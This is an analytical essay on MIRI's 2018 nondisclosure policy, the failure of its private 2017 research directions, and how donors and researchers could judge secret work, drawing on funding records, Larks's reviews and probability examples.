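Kmett was the best-known programmer MIRI hired. He maintained many of Haskell's most important libraries, collections of code that other programmers reuse. He had also popularised "lenses", tools for reading or changing one part of a large data structure. Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor to MIRI, initially funded his position.

Much of Kmett's work was public, but it is weak evidence about the private research, because MIRI said when it hired him that his research was independent of the new directions and not part of its core focus. He was developing a programming language and other tools to help people write very complex programs with known desirable properties. Soares considered this very ambitious and thought the world would be better off with languages that were both efficient and suited to strong mathematical guarantees.

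Kmett wrote some of his code live on the video site Twitch. In *Haskell Live-Coding, Session 19, Relational Programming, Part 4*, he worked on "guanxi", which awesome.facts.dev's *guanxi* lists as an exploration of relational programming in Haskell. An ordinary addition function takes 2 and 3 and returns 5. In relational programming, the programmer states that *x* + *y* = *z*, and the program can find whichever value is missing. Given 2 and the sum 5, it finds 3, and given only the sum, it can list the pairs of whole numbers that add up to it. Relational programming is a way to write programs that search for solutions, but there is no evidence that MIRI used it to look for an alternative to gradient descent.

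Kmett wrote in a comment on Arthur's post, about sixteen months after he started working with MIRI, that he worked "around the edges" of its research. He looked for obstacles in neighbouring subjects that he could remove to help MIRI, and he sometimes joined a private project to suggest another way of seeing the problem or to offer a library. He did not do more in private partly because some of his projects needed "a lot more outside feedback". MIRI let him work this way, but the staff on its private projects also needed outside feedback, which the policy made much harder to get. Kmett later left to become head of software at Groq, an AI chip company.

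### What the researchers said about the work

Shlegeris came closest to describing the daily work. In his 2019 session, he wrote that his part of the private research involved "thinking about various kinds of math and implementing things related to the math", but he did not say which kinds of math.

Somebody asked Shlegeris about the general motivation behind MIRI's research. Speaking only for himself, he predicted that ordinary machine learning would produce powerful systems that nobody could interpret, and that their goals might change as they improved themselves. He did not think that better tools for inspecting networks or adversarial training could solve this, so he saw hope only if the people building such systems came to understand their own work much more clearly. A commenter pointed out that this was an argument for needing a different approach, but not a reason to think that a particular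 one would work. Shlegeris could hardly give such a reason without describing the private research. Elsewhere in the session, he called his decision to work on MIRI's approach rather than somebody else's one of the main gambles of his career.

Soares gave one more clue in MIRI's December 2019 appeal, where he wrote that the year's progress had been slower than expected but steady. As an example, he described realising that order theory was the right tool for three problems that had seemed unrelated. Order theory is the mathematics of relations such as "is contained in", where two things may have no order. For instance, {1, 2} is contained in {1, 2, 3}, but neither {1, 2} nor {2, 3} contains the other. Computer scientists use order theory to compare types and to describe how a program gradually gains information, so it would fit well with MIRI's other tools. But Soares did not name the three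 problems, and he added "or something along those lines", so he may have mentioned order theory only as an illustration.

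## How did the private research end, and did the policy end with it?

MIRI stopped focusing on the 2017 directions in December 2020, when Nate Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". MIRI was still applying its nondisclosure policy to most of its other research at the time, and it does not appear to have announced a repeal since.

### From high expectations to failure

At the end of 2018, MIRI had high hopes for the new research and was spending accordingly. In its fundraising appeal that November, MIRI (2018) anticipated a budget of $4.4 million to $5.5 million. It spent about $6 million in 2019, nearly three times as much as in 2017.

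In its review of 2018, MIRI called progress on the new directions "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations". But it wrote that the work was going significantly slower than it wanted, partly because of the usual difficulties of developing software.

Outsiders could not check this, and MIRI soon stopped publishing the forecasts that had let them check some of its other work. For 2018, Scott Garrabrant had predicted progress of 3 out of 5 ("modest") in two areas of agent foundations and 2 in three others. The published results matched his forecast in two areas and fell short in three. More of the research had stayed private than he expected, so MIRI warned readers not to treat these grades as measuring its overall progress. It made no forecasts for 2019 because it found it too hard to predict what it would disclose.

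In the December 2019 appeal, MIRI (2019) quoted Soares as saying that he felt a little less confused each week. He had expected more exciting results by then and was disappointed by how much time he had spent clearing up his own confusions. But he thought the project was on a productive track and expected such results "reasonably soon". He noted that years can pass between sizeable results in this kind of research. MIRI was optimistic that more staff would speed up progress.

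Feeling less confused is weak evidence that a project will succeed, because a researcher can understand a framework very well before finding that it cannot do what they built it for. Soares hoped for results on the main obstacles to alignment, but after almost three years he reported none.

A year later, MIRI (2020) published Soares's verdict that the project had largely failed, "in the sense that neither Eliezer nor I have sufficient hope in it" to keep it as their main focus. The two were deciding how to spend their time, and Soares did not report a proof that an alternative to gradient descent was impossible or an experiment that refuted the theory. He and many of his colleagues still had some hope in the theory, and thought that someone might rescue the projects by finding and correcting mistakes in MIRI's approach.

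MIRI only partly explained why its leaders had changed their minds within a year. In March 2020 it had moved most of its operations to more rural areas because of the pandemic, and many researchers spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups. They felt they were getting feedback faster, running more experiments on the questions that mattered most, and changing direction more often. Their biggest change was to move away from the 2017 research directions.

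The researchers may therefore have given up because they had started to test their doubts more directly. In that case, their experiments would be some of the best evidence about what went wrong, but MIRI did not describe them. People who lived together and saw few outsiders may also have made each other more pessimistic than the evidence justified.

### Giving up under a deadline

Soares said he lost hope mainly because the work was going too slowly. He argued that alignment researchers need to finish before somebody builds AGI, so they should drop a project that is too slow, even if it might eventually succeed, and choose one with a real chance of affecting how developers build the first AGI systems.

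As an example with invented numbers, suppose an old project has a 40% chance of resting on a sound theory but needs another 20 years, while a new project has a 10% chance of working and would take 10 years. If AGI is 12 years away, the researchers should switch, because the old project can't finish in time. If AGI is 25 years away, they should stay with the old project, because there is time for either and the old one is more likely to work. If they are unsure which date is right, they should switch only if they give the later one less than a 25% chance. At 25%, the old project's chance of success is 25% of 40%, or 10%, the same as the new project's.

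The argument therefore depends on both how slow the work is and how soon AGI will arrive. In 2017, MIRI's staff still thought there was a medium-to-high chance that AGI would not exist by 2035. By 2020, its leaders may have expected AGI sooner, thought the research needed much more than 15 years, or had less confidence in the theory than Soares's statement suggests. He gave no figures for any of these.

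Later events make their impatience look reasonable. In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI wrote that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more impressive than some of its staff expected. A poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023 gave a median estimate of nine years until AGI. A foundational project that had shown little after three years was unlikely to replace gradient descent within nine years.

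But the argument also requires a better project to switch to, and MIRI did not have one. In the same December 2020 statement, it wrote that it was still searching for plans and that its research leaders remained quite pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen from others.

Soares was also deciding only what MIRI should do. A researcher elsewhere who expected AGI in 2060 might have thought the project well worth continuing, but MIRI could not hand it over without showing them the work.

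### Three possible causes

Soares was unsure whether the project had failed because MIRI carried it out badly, because the problem was inherently difficult, or because the underlying theory was flawed.

An outside expert with access to the work might be able to find signs of each. If MIRI had carried out the project badly, its records might show that the software kept breaking before anyone could use it to test the main idea. If the problem was simply very hard, a new learning method might have worked on small puzzles but needed another year of new ideas for each slightly larger one. If the theory was flawed, parts of the system might have become unreadable as soon as it learned anything complicated, as Charlie Steiner had predicted for any replacement for neural networks. These examples are guesses about what the records could contain. In all three cases, outsiders would have seen no results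 and only a few reports of slow progress.

MIRI publicly mentioned software delays in 2018 and a shortage of suitable engineers, which both fit the idea that it struggled to carry out the project. Its staff still had some hope, which suggests that they had not found a fatal flaw in the theory. This evidence is weak, because most software projects run late and people who have spent years on a theory are often slow to accept that it is flawed.

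Publishing the work might not have settled the question, since Soares had access to all of it and still did not know the answer. But he was judging his own project, and outsiders can notice what a team has missed, as Buck Shlegeris did with Thomas Kwa's team.

Why the research failed matters to anyone deciding what to work on next. If MIRI carried out a good idea badly, a more experienced team could try again. If the problem was too hard, a new attempt would make sense only for a team with far more time or people. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat the work.

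The cause of the failure also affects whether the work would be safe to release. A theory that cannot work is unlikely to help anyone build AGI, so MIRI could publish it as a warning to others. But if the theory is sound and MIRI failed to develop it, a more capable team might use it to build powerful AI. MIRI's uncertainty about the cause was therefore a reason to keep the work private, although doing so also made it harder for anyone to find out the cause.

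### What happened to the researchers

MIRI described three groups among the staff who had worked on the 2017 directions, but gave no names or numbers. Some left because MIRI was moving away from work that particularly suited them. Others tried to rescue the original research, and the rest moved on to different experiments. MIRI considered taking in a wider range of projects, committing to an entirely new approach, or continuing some of the old ideas in another form.

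Some of the research continued after December 2020. According to the 2024 strategy update, MIRI gave "smaller-scale support" to both the 2017 directions and agent foundations during 2021 and 2022, while it looked for more promising plans. MIRI has not said when work on the 2017 directions ended or whether the attempts to rescue it found anything.

Soares later recalled that morale was low in these years and that he saw few hopeful paths. When MIRI changed its leadership in 2023, its board gave Yudkowsky, Soares and Malo Bourgon separate budgets for technical research because the three disagreed about which directions were most promising.

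By January 2024, Soares and Yudkowsky both believed that humanity should not be attempting technical alignment at its current level of intelligence. They thought people should first find ways to enhance human intelligence, then leave alignment to the smarter humans who resulted. This makes it unlikely that either would return to the 2017 directions soon.

### Was it a good bet?

In a discussion of MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee who has held several positions there, called the failed research "absolutely the right bet" but thought it had produced "(essentially) nothing". He described it as an ambitious project by many people to develop a speculative idea that could have been amazing. He noted that he could not speak for Soares, Yudkowsky or Bourgon.

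Sabien dated this research push to "2020/2021", which does not match the rest of the record. MIRI began the 2017 directions three years earlier and moved away from them in 2020. He may have been remembering when the project failed instead of when it started. He could also have meant one of the staff's later experiments, or the attempt to rescue the original work. He did not name the 2017 directions, but they fit his description best because they were MIRI's largest focus for several years.

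The private research may have been worth trying even though it failed. To judge that, an outsider would need to know how likely success had seemed, how much the research cost, and what else MIRI could have done with the money. MIRI spent about $17 million between 2018 and 2020, but that total includes all its other research, recruitment and offices. In its main public statements about the private research, MIRI did not give a probability of success.

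Sabien thought that MIRI's staff were "pretty calibrated" when they told each other a project's chance of working, meaning that projects they gave a 20% chance succeeded about 20% of the time. The few forecasts that outsiders can check are less impressive. Garrabrant's predictions for 2018 were too optimistic in three of five areas and too pessimistic in none, although the unexpected secrecy explains some of the gap. A year before he gave up, Soares also expected exciting results. These examples don't disprove Sabien's claim, because nobody can judge calibration from so few cases, and the private estimates may have been more cautious.

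Sabien rated the agent foundations team much more highly, calling it a "slam dunk" that produced a lot of good research. Other researchers can read many of that team's papers and decide whether they agree.

### The policy after December 2020

Whether the failure of the 2017 directions ended the policy depends partly on what the policy covered, which MIRI described in two ways. In its November 2018 appeal, MIRI wrote that it had adopted nondisclosure "for this research", meaning the new directions, but in its review of 2018 it referred to a policy for its "research overall". Under the narrower description, the policy would have had little left to cover once MIRI gave up on the directions.

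When MIRI announced in December 2020 that its largest private project had failed, it was still keeping most of its other research private and gave no sign that it planned to stop. It wrote that it had been running many other research programmes in parallel and that the bulk of this work was "nondisclosed-by-default as well". It also warned that its public work was, as a rule, unrepresentative of its research as a whole.

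MIRI still published some substantial work. In 2020, Garrabrant released Cartesian frames, a mathematical way to describe an agent without assuming a permanent boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities one is considering. Evan Hubinger, whose research was public by default, published a comparison of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI.

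### Secrecy on Kwa's team

The most detailed public account of secrecy at MIRI after 2020 comes from Kwa, whose team began work with Soares in September 2022. In the dialogue by Bird Concept and colleagues, Kwa recalled that Soares withheld most of his detailed ideas on how intelligence works from the team because the ideas were close to capabilities insights. As Kwa understood it, Soares thought the team could do good work without these ideas if its members were good at research. Soares also thought the team was too unlikely to succeed for the benefits of sharing the ideas to outweigh the risk, by Kwa's account.

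This reasoning is partly circular. The team's low chance of success was a reason to withhold the ideas, but withholding them probably lowered that chance further. Kwa thought it more likely than not that the project would have gone better with full access to Soares's ideas. He also argued that, because the team was stuck, its work was probably not very dangerous and it needed more guidance.

Because of the secrecy, the team did not know all the reasons for the claim it was investigating. Soares had predicted a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities carry over to new situations but its alignment does not. For example, a system trained to be helpful in an office might become able to run a company without remaining helpful. Kwa wrote that Soares had explanations for why this would happen, but that Kwa had not heard some of them for security reasons.

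One of the dialogue's hosts compared this to the Manhattan Project, where managers divided the work so that few people understood the whole plan. Kwa had heard similar complaints from past MIRI employees, but he thought his situation was different. His team had to solve part of the problem almost from scratch, without Soares's detailed ideas to guide them, rather than complete a defined piece of a larger project.

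Jeremy Gillen, who joined the team in May 2023, thought the security rules were "basically reasonable". He agreed that the project had failed to solve any part of alignment, but wrote that he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. Gillen joined late and particularly valued the guidance Soares gave in the final months, so he may have missed the period when secrecy caused the most difficulty.

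After the others had finished, Soares added that, as he remembered it, another member of the team, Vivek Hebbar, had asked him to mentor the group. Soares had been happy to provide money but reluctant to give much of his attention, and they had settled on occasional meetings. This helps explain why the team saw so little of him, but he did not say why he had kept his ideas from them.

Kwa's account shows that secrecy at MIRI continued for at least two years after the 2017 directions ended, but it doesn't show that the 2018 rule was still in force. That rule covered researchers' own results, whereas the restrictions on Kwa's team mainly applied to ideas that came from Soares. MIRI may have relaxed the policy by then, or Soares may have made a separate arrangement for this team.

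### The move to policy work

MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. It decided that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that its best hope was to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI systems smarter than humans. In the January 2024 update, it explained this change at length and promised to share its view of the situation with a wide audience. It also planned to expand its research team, partly to communicate its results better. But it did not mention the nondisclosure policy in the update.

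After that, MIRI had much less research to keep private. MIRI (2024) announced in June that Garrabrant and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month to work independently. That December, a staff member replied in *What is MIRI currently doing* (2024) that MIRI was still doing some alignment research, "though much less than before". In an end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) wrote that it had started to scale back this research in late 2020. In December 2025, MIRI (2025) listed two teams working to stop the race to superintelligence, one for communications and one for governance.

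MIRI's governance work is much more open. Its technical governance team publishes papers on the team's website, and MIRI advertised a fellowship with the team for 2026. In October 2026, MIRI updated a public memo that collects statements by the Chinese government and prominent figures about international cooperation on AI.

MIRI could have kept the 2018 policy unchanged and still published nearly everything its governance team wrote, so this openness does not mean that it abandoned the policy. The 2018 rule usually required published work to have an obvious benefit to safety. A memo meant to persuade governments to cooperate has such a benefit, but only if people read it. A collection of diplomatic statements also seems unlikely to help anyone build a more powerful AI.

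MIRI now wants governments to halt AI development, so it has a strong reason not to publish anything that might speed it up. But after GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some of MIRI's staff thought it more plausible that people could build a catastrophically dangerous AGI with few or no new algorithms. That would weaken the case for keeping MIRI's old ideas private, as Soares had accepted in 2018.

The policy has probably faded in importance without anyone formally ending it. In his comments on the 2025 fundraiser, Sabien wrote that MIRI had adopted "closed-by-default research years ago", but did not say whether it still applied. The last clear public statement that the policy was in force dates from December 2020, unless Soares or Yudkowsky said more in interviews, including those around their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

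### The missing post-mortem

MIRI does not appear to have released the private research or published a detailed account of why it failed. Under the 2018 rule, the results of the abandoned projects stayed private without any further decision by MIRI.

Writing up the private research would also have become harder over time, because some of the people who understood it had left, and those who stayed were looking for better plans and believed they had a deadline. But lack of time is not a complete explanation, because MIRI's staff wrote up many of their background views on AI risk in 2021 and 2022. They could have put a small part of that effort into a short post-mortem.

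MIRI could have given such an account without including any algorithms. It could have said how many people worked on each theme, how far they got, which of Soares's three causes it thought most likely, and which early assumptions it no longer believed. Some of this might have been sensitive, since a list of abandoned approaches helps a rival decide what not to try. But the number of people and the general reasons for the delays would have revealed very little about how to build AGI.

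Gillen's experience shows how useful a record of earlier work can be. He began with a simple model of an agent that could learn more detailed facts about the world without changing what its goal meant. His teammate Peter Barnett noticed that the agent could not plan to gather evidence. To fix this, they had to let it predict its own future planning, which is difficult because an agent cannot fully work out its later thoughts in advance. They had unintentionally run into one of the problems behind MIRI's earlier research on logical induction and on trusting a more intelligent successor.

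Gillen recognised the problem because MIRI had published that research, and he gained respect for it. But a researcher who hits one of the obstacles that stopped the 2017 directions would have no way to know that MIRI had already run into it.

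## How could donors and other researchers judge work they could not see?

A group that withholds its results because they might be dangerous looks the same from the outside as a group with no results. A donor in 2019 could see MIRI's budget, its staff list and a few reports of steady progress on the private research. MIRI could have shown all of these even if the research was poor.

### What silence tells a donor

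Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability after seeing new evidence, shows how much a donor can learn from a group's silence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a donor thinks there is a 20% chance that a group's work is strong. If the group normally publishes its results, it might have a 10% chance of publishing nothing for a year if its work is strong, and a 90% chance if it is weak. After a silent year, the chance that the work is strong is:

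(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 3%

The fraction is the chance that the work is strong and the group stays silent, divided by the total chance that the group stays silent.

A group with a policy like MIRI's would usually stay silent even if its work was strong. If the chance of silence is 80% for strong work and 95% for weak work, the result is:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 17%

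A donor should nearly write off a group that normally publishes its research but has released nothing, but learns very little when a group that keeps its research private does the same. MIRI's silence was therefore not good evidence for critics who thought its research was failing or for supporters who thought it had important secrets. Donors had to judge the private research mostly from other evidence, such as MIRI's earlier papers or the opinions of people who knew its staff.

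A longer silence gives the donor more evidence. Five silent years would lower the estimate for the closed group from 20% to about 10% if each year counted as separate evidence, but the true effect would be smaller because a group that keeps everything private is silent each year for the same reason.

The decision to become secretive may be evidence too. A group with nothing to show has a motive to stop showing its work. If weak groups were twice as likely as strong ones to adopt secrecy, a donor who had put the chance that MIRI was strong at 20% should lower it to about 11% on hearing of the new policy. However, a group that has just found something dangerous also has a motive for secrecy, so it is hard to know which way to adjust. MIRI had published logical induction two years before the announcement, so it is less likely that the policy was hiding a lack of ability. But that paper was mathematics,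 so it is weaker evidence of MIRI's ability in software, which made up much of the private research.

Secrecy is also weaker evidence of an idea's quality than it may seem. In a comment under the dialogue about Thomas Kwa's team, Nate Soares wrote that he thought he might have ideas that could speed up capabilities, but that this was very different from being confident that any of them worked, since most ideas don't. A cautious researcher might well keep an idea private if it had a 2% chance of helping someone build AGI sooner, even though it would probably be worthless. So a donor who hears that a group has dangerous secrets can't infer that the group has much confidence in them.

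### What the large funders said

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, made a new grant to MIRI in February 2019, about three months after MIRI announced the policy. Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of the "basic pros and cons" of supporting MIRI was much the same as in earlier write-ups, and that a committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgements. In 2020, it gave the same explanation for a two-year grant of $7,703,750. It did not mention the private research or say whether anyone on the committee had seen it.

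If the advantages were the same as before, they probably came largely from research MIRI had already published. According to Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviews AI safety charities, Open Philanthropy made its three-year grant to MIRI in 2017 largely because one reviewer was impressed by logical induction. By 2020 that result was four years old, and most of the money was going to other work.

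MIRI (2020) reported that the 2020 grant, together with about $1.06 million still due from the 2019 grant, would provide $4.38 million a year for two years, or roughly 60% of its expected budget. About $1.46 million of the 2020 grant came through a partnership between Open Philanthropy and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX.

MIRI published the rest of the year's figures in December 2020, in the same post where it reported that its main research had largely failed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given it $903,000 over the year, including a new award of $563,000, and other contributors about $1.1 million. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million that year, partly because it had moved staff during the pandemic. It decided to skip a formal fundraiser that winter and make its case to donors once its plans were more solid.

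The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) lists a slightly smaller grant of $543,000 to MIRI from Jaan Tallinn, one of three funders who used the process. Six recommenders estimated how much good each extra dollar would do at each organisation. The funders then chose how much to rely on each recommender and made some final adjustments. The fund did not give reasons for individual grants, so the announcement does not show what the recommenders thought of MIRI's secrecy.

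This process favoured organisations that at least one recommender was excited about, even if the others were not. That suits secret research, because a single recommender who knows the work well can get it funded. But a recommender who merely likes the researchers can also get it funded. Four of the six recommenders did not agree to have their names published, so outsiders could not judge how close they were to MIRI.

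Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund provided more than four-fifths of the support MIRI listed for 2020. The fundraiser at the end of 2019 brought in $601,120 from more than 250 donors, according to MIRI's *February 2020 Newsletter* (2020). That total, which includes matching funds, is about a tenth of what MIRI spent in 2019. Small donors who disliked the policy could stop giving without much affecting MIRI's budget, so in practice any financial pressure to explain the research had to come from a few large funders. They may have applied it privately, but neither they nor MIRI reported it.

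### Larks's reviews

Larks was the most persistent of the small donors who tried to judge MIRI from outside. Each December, Larks compared what AI safety organisations had published with what they had spent, then chose where to donate. Larks wrote these reviews as a supporter of MIRI, having given to it for many years and been a summer fellow there when it was still the Singularity Institute.

Larks had started to worry before the announcement. In 2017, MIRI counted technical posts on its research forum among its main achievements of the year. Larks thought the posts seemed interesting but unfinished, and warned that MIRI might produce valuable research that outsiders would find increasingly hard to judge.

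A year later Larks wrote that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" in 2018, with a few exceptions, and found this very awkward. Charlatans can exploit donors who fund anyone claiming that their work is important and must be secret, but donors who refuse give researchers a financial reason to reveal dangerous ideas. Larks thought MIRI was the sort of organisation that might really need secrecy, but listed other possible reasons for publishing nothing. The researchers might have failed to produce anything, be hiding wrongdoing, or have found that "it is fun to fool ourselves into thinking we have exciting secrets".

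Larks considered a few ways out. Donors could trust researchers whose moral code they knew and understood, but Larks did not think MIRI's staff met this standard, and said the same of many other organisations. Major donors could read the private research and vouch for it, but if MIRI had arranged this, it had not told Larks. Employees might also expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous ideas. (Jessica Taylor's posts in 2021 were a partial example, though she had left before the announcement.)

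Larks printed each year's decision in a simple cipher, so that readers could make up their own minds first. All three decisions under the policy went against MIRI:

| Year | MIRI's spending | Reserves | Larks's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.75 million | about 1.5 years | Could not donate "in good faith" without disclosure |
| 2019 | $6.0 million | about 1.4 years | The same |
| 2020 | $7.5 million | about 2.1 years | Not without tangible evidence, after several years |

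Larks's objections in 2018 and 2019 included MIRI's large budget as well as its secrecy. In 2020 Larks still thought that MIRI had good people and a good track record, and that the little research it released was strong.

The 2019 review contains some indirect evidence that isolation was harming MIRI's work. Two academic philosophers had published criticisms of functional decision theory, MIRI's account of how a rational agent should choose. Larks thought their objections mostly missed the point, but that the philosophers had shown convincingly that MIRI's researchers misunderstood some of the academic work they were arguing against. Larks suspected that secrecy had made this isolation worse. MIRI replied that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal, had just accepted one of its papers on the subject. The theory was public and older than the policy, so the misunderstandings cannot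 have started with the policy. But outsiders were able to find them because they could read the theory, and nobody outside MIRI could check the private research in this way.

Larks gave little weight to MIRI's admission that progress in 2019 had been slower than expected, because organisations differ so much in how hard they try to sell themselves. In hindsight, the admission was a useful warning. A charity has much more reason to tell donors that its secret research is going well than that it is going badly, so donors should give more weight to an admission of disappointment than to a claim of success.

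The failure of the 2017 directions does not by itself prove that Larks was right, since a good bet can fail. Larks had a better reason, which was that donors could read other groups' work. In all three years Larks chose to support the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at the University of California, Berkeley, after being impressed by its published work. A small donor can turn down a secretive group without showing that its work is bad, as long as the money would probably do more good elsewhere. A large funder faces a different choice because it may have more money than the groups that publish their work can use well. This might explain how Larks and Open Philanthropy could reach opposite decisions without disagreeing much about MIRI.

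### Ben Pace's case for trust

In a late 2019 discussion of the Center for Applied Rationality, Ben Pace said that outsiders could judge MIRI by how well it had explained itself in the past. He had supported donating to MIRI for several years without understanding its technical research. He had read much of the reasoning that led MIRI to work on AI risk and found it coherent, and he thought MIRI had been surprisingly successful in recognising the danger. He therefore expected MIRI to be sensible about things he understood less well.

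MIRI's papers had rarely affected Pace's opinion, because he mostly found them confusing. He recalled that MIRI wrote many formal papers in time for the Puerto Rico conference, in case a research field suddenly appeared, but that hardly anyone read them or built on them. When Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski published their introduction to embedded agency in 2018, Pace felt for the first time that he understood what the research was about. He concluded that MIRI alternated between years of concentrating on research and periods of explaining it, and he did not mind if it now spent another three or four years without trying to explain its work.

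This is a reasonable way to judge people whose work is hard to read. It also answers part of Larks's complaint, since regular papers would not have helped Pace much. But noticing a problem early and solving it take different abilities. Embedded agency was also a poor guide to the 2017 directions, which used different methods and relied much more on engineers. Soares, Yudkowsky and Fallenstein had helped to develop both kinds of research, so Pace had some reason to trust the newer work, but less than if the same team had continued the same work.

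Pace's trust also had a time limit. He thought that researchers who take difficult steps in private eventually need to return with something others can build on, and guessed that they should start with about five years at most. He also said that letting others check their work is often one of the main ways people find out *for themselves* whether they have learned something true. He was writing about the Center for Applied Rationality, but made the point about research in general. By 2022, five years after the 2017 directions began, MIRI had published other work, but no explanation of those directions that others could build on.

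### Do secret projects make worse decisions?

Some critics thought that secrecy would damage the research as well as hide it. The American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz made a general argument of this kind in a 1989 essay on military technology. He distinguished ordinary errors, which people can correct without embarrassing anyone powerful, from "cherished" errors, which powerful people want to keep for reasons of prestige, politics or money. In open science, people argue about cherished errors in journals and at public meetings, but critics in a secret project cannot call on outside experts. Kantrowitz thought the side with more political strength therefore usually wins. This would most harm ambitious projects, which are likely to begin with several false starts.

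Kantrowitz took one of his examples from the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency. Its former director, Admiral Bobby Inman, had objected to public research on cryptography because a handful of mathematicians might show other countries that their own codes were insecure. Kantrowitz pointed out that this assumed a small open group could find things that those countries' best secret programmes would miss, and asked whether, if so, the NSA might be missing things too.

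Kantrowitz argued that the drawbacks of secrecy grow with time. He thought the Manhattan Project succeeded because secrecy works well for a short time, while people still have the habits they learned in open science. In an online discussion of the essay, one commenter replied that the NSA had probably discovered differential cryptanalysis, an important method of attacking ciphers, years before it appeared in public research. The commenter accepted that secrecy has drawbacks but doubted that they grow with time, since secretive agencies and defence companies did not seem dramatically worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s.

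MIRI's private research fits some of this argument. It was ambitious, it needed changes of direction, and its leaders had helped to invent it, so any basic flaw was likely to be in an idea they cherished. An engineer who doubted the theory would have had to persuade Soares or Yudkowsky without being able to quote an outside expert who had read it. But Soares and Yudkowsky gave up on the project after less than four years, and MIRI announced this publicly. Leaders who were mainly protecting their reputations would probably have kept going for longer, or dropped it quietly. Outsiders cannot tell whether open criticism would have led them to the same decision in 2018 instead of 2020.

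Secrecy can also distort outsiders' judgement. In a later forum post, a reader complained that other researchers had to either trust MIRI's conclusions blindly or risk repeating its hidden mistakes. The reader also suspected that people were holding back simple or strange ideas because they assumed MIRI had already tried them in secret. If this happened often, the secrecy discouraged research that MIRI had never done.

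### Funding people without believing them

In another discussion, a LessWrong commenter pointed out that secrecy about dangerous ideas lets people "unaccountably lie about their private insight" into them. The commenter still saw a case for funding such work. They argued that Yudkowsky had shown in his public writing that he understood the alignment problem, and that donors had then given him something like tenure, which lets a professor work without constantly proving the work's value.

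The commenter suggested that donors could give researchers tenure without taking instructions from them based on work nobody else can see. Someone replied that they did not object to tenure in this case, but that many AI researchers say they have important secrets. Without evidence, outsiders should assume a near-zero chance that any particular researcher's secrets are enough to produce AGI.

MIRI influenced other researchers as well as spending donors' money, and it could be worth funding even if researchers should not simply defer to its judgment. In December 2020, its research leaders were still pessimistic about most of the alignment proposals they had seen. A young researcher might reasonably have avoided a popular approach because of this. But if the pessimism rested partly on private work, the researcher could not check it and had good reason to give more weight to the objections MIRI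 had published.

The obvious reply to these critics is that publishing a dangerous idea to prove it exists would defeat the purpose of keeping it secret. A vague hint would not convince a sceptical donor, and a working demonstration that did would also show AI companies that the approach was worth copying. If donors funded only groups that published, careful researchers would lose funding to careless ones. A donor who believes that some alignment research is dangerous therefore has to accept some uncertainty about whether that research is any good.

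This is a convincing reason not to demand the ideas themselves, but a much weaker reason to withhold basic facts such as a project's size, cost and end date.

### The 2025 exchange with donors

During MIRI's 2025 fundraiser, a commenter asked for a list of its outputs and budgets for the previous several years. For each project too dangerous to describe, the commenter suggested that MIRI give the number of hours worked, the general type of project, whether it was still running and any effects.

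Sabien replied that people were giving secrecy a little too much weight in explaining why MIRI published no complete list of outputs and budgets. The main reason, he said, was that MIRI wanted the freedom to try many unusual things, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail. It had adopted closed-by-default research for a different reason, the fear of speeding up progress towards superintelligence. MIRI did publish some lists and budget figures in some years. He thought donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should give less of their money to MIRI.

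The commenter was only partly satisfied, and asked which projects had succeeded or failed, how MIRI could tell, and how much each had cost. They named several other charities that also change direction often but still answer such questions. Sabien, now giving only his own opinion, offered the verdicts on the agent foundations team and the failed research push. He added a few lessons, including that projects need an owner with a clear vision and that small, clear projects succeed more often than large, vague ones. He explained that MIRI usually decided whether something was worth doing and then looked for the money, rather than dividing a fixed budget between projects. He could not give outsiders useful comparisons between past and future projects, because MIRI meant to try things unlike anything it had done before.

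Sabien was candid about what donors should expect, and his answer is a good reason for MIRI not to promise particular results. But MIRI could have listed its finished projects and their costs without limiting what it did next. Examples would also have made his lessons more useful, since donors cannot tell how large or vague the failed projects were.

The 2018 policy explains why donors could not read the private research. But if Sabien is right, the policy is only partly to blame for the accountability problem, because MIRI would not have published full accounts of its projects even without it.

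### Ways to check secret research

MIRI and its donors had several ways to make the private research easier to judge without publishing it. One was to show it to a few outside reviewers, as some AI companies now do with outside assessors, who could have told donors whether the work was worth funding without describing it. Suppose a reviewer judges correctly 80% of the time. A donor who started at 17%, the estimate for the closed group after a silent year, should move to about 46% after a favourable review and about 5% after an unfavourable one. The donor would learn far more from a single imperfect review than from several years of silence.

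A suitable reviewer would have been hard to find. Few people understood this kind of research, and many of them were friends or former colleagues of MIRI's staff. An AI company's best engineers might have judged the software well, but they were also most able to use it. Any reviewer might also accidentally reveal something. MIRI could have reduced these problems by letting its funders choose from a short list of people it trusted, and by agreeing beforehand that donors would get the verdict even if it was bad. It has not said that it did anything like this for the 2017 directions.

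Another possibility, which the 2018 policy did not include, was timed release, in which a group promises to publish its results after, say, five years unless it gives a reason to delay a particular one. This would not help donors at first, but after five years they could hold the group's silence against it almost as much as they would an open group's. A deadline would also stop people from forgetting what they had hidden. Larks knew of something the institute had decided in 2010 not to publish. As far as Larks knew, the institute had never released it, and Larks wondered whether everyone had forgotten it.

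MIRI could also have made sealed predictions. A researcher writes down a prediction, adds some random text, and runs the document through a hash function, a program that turns any document into a short string of characters. The researcher then publishes the string, which reveals almost nothing, because the random text prevents anyone from finding the prediction by testing likely guesses. Years later the researcher publishes the document, and anyone can run it through the same program and check that the strings match, which confirms that nobody has changed the prediction.

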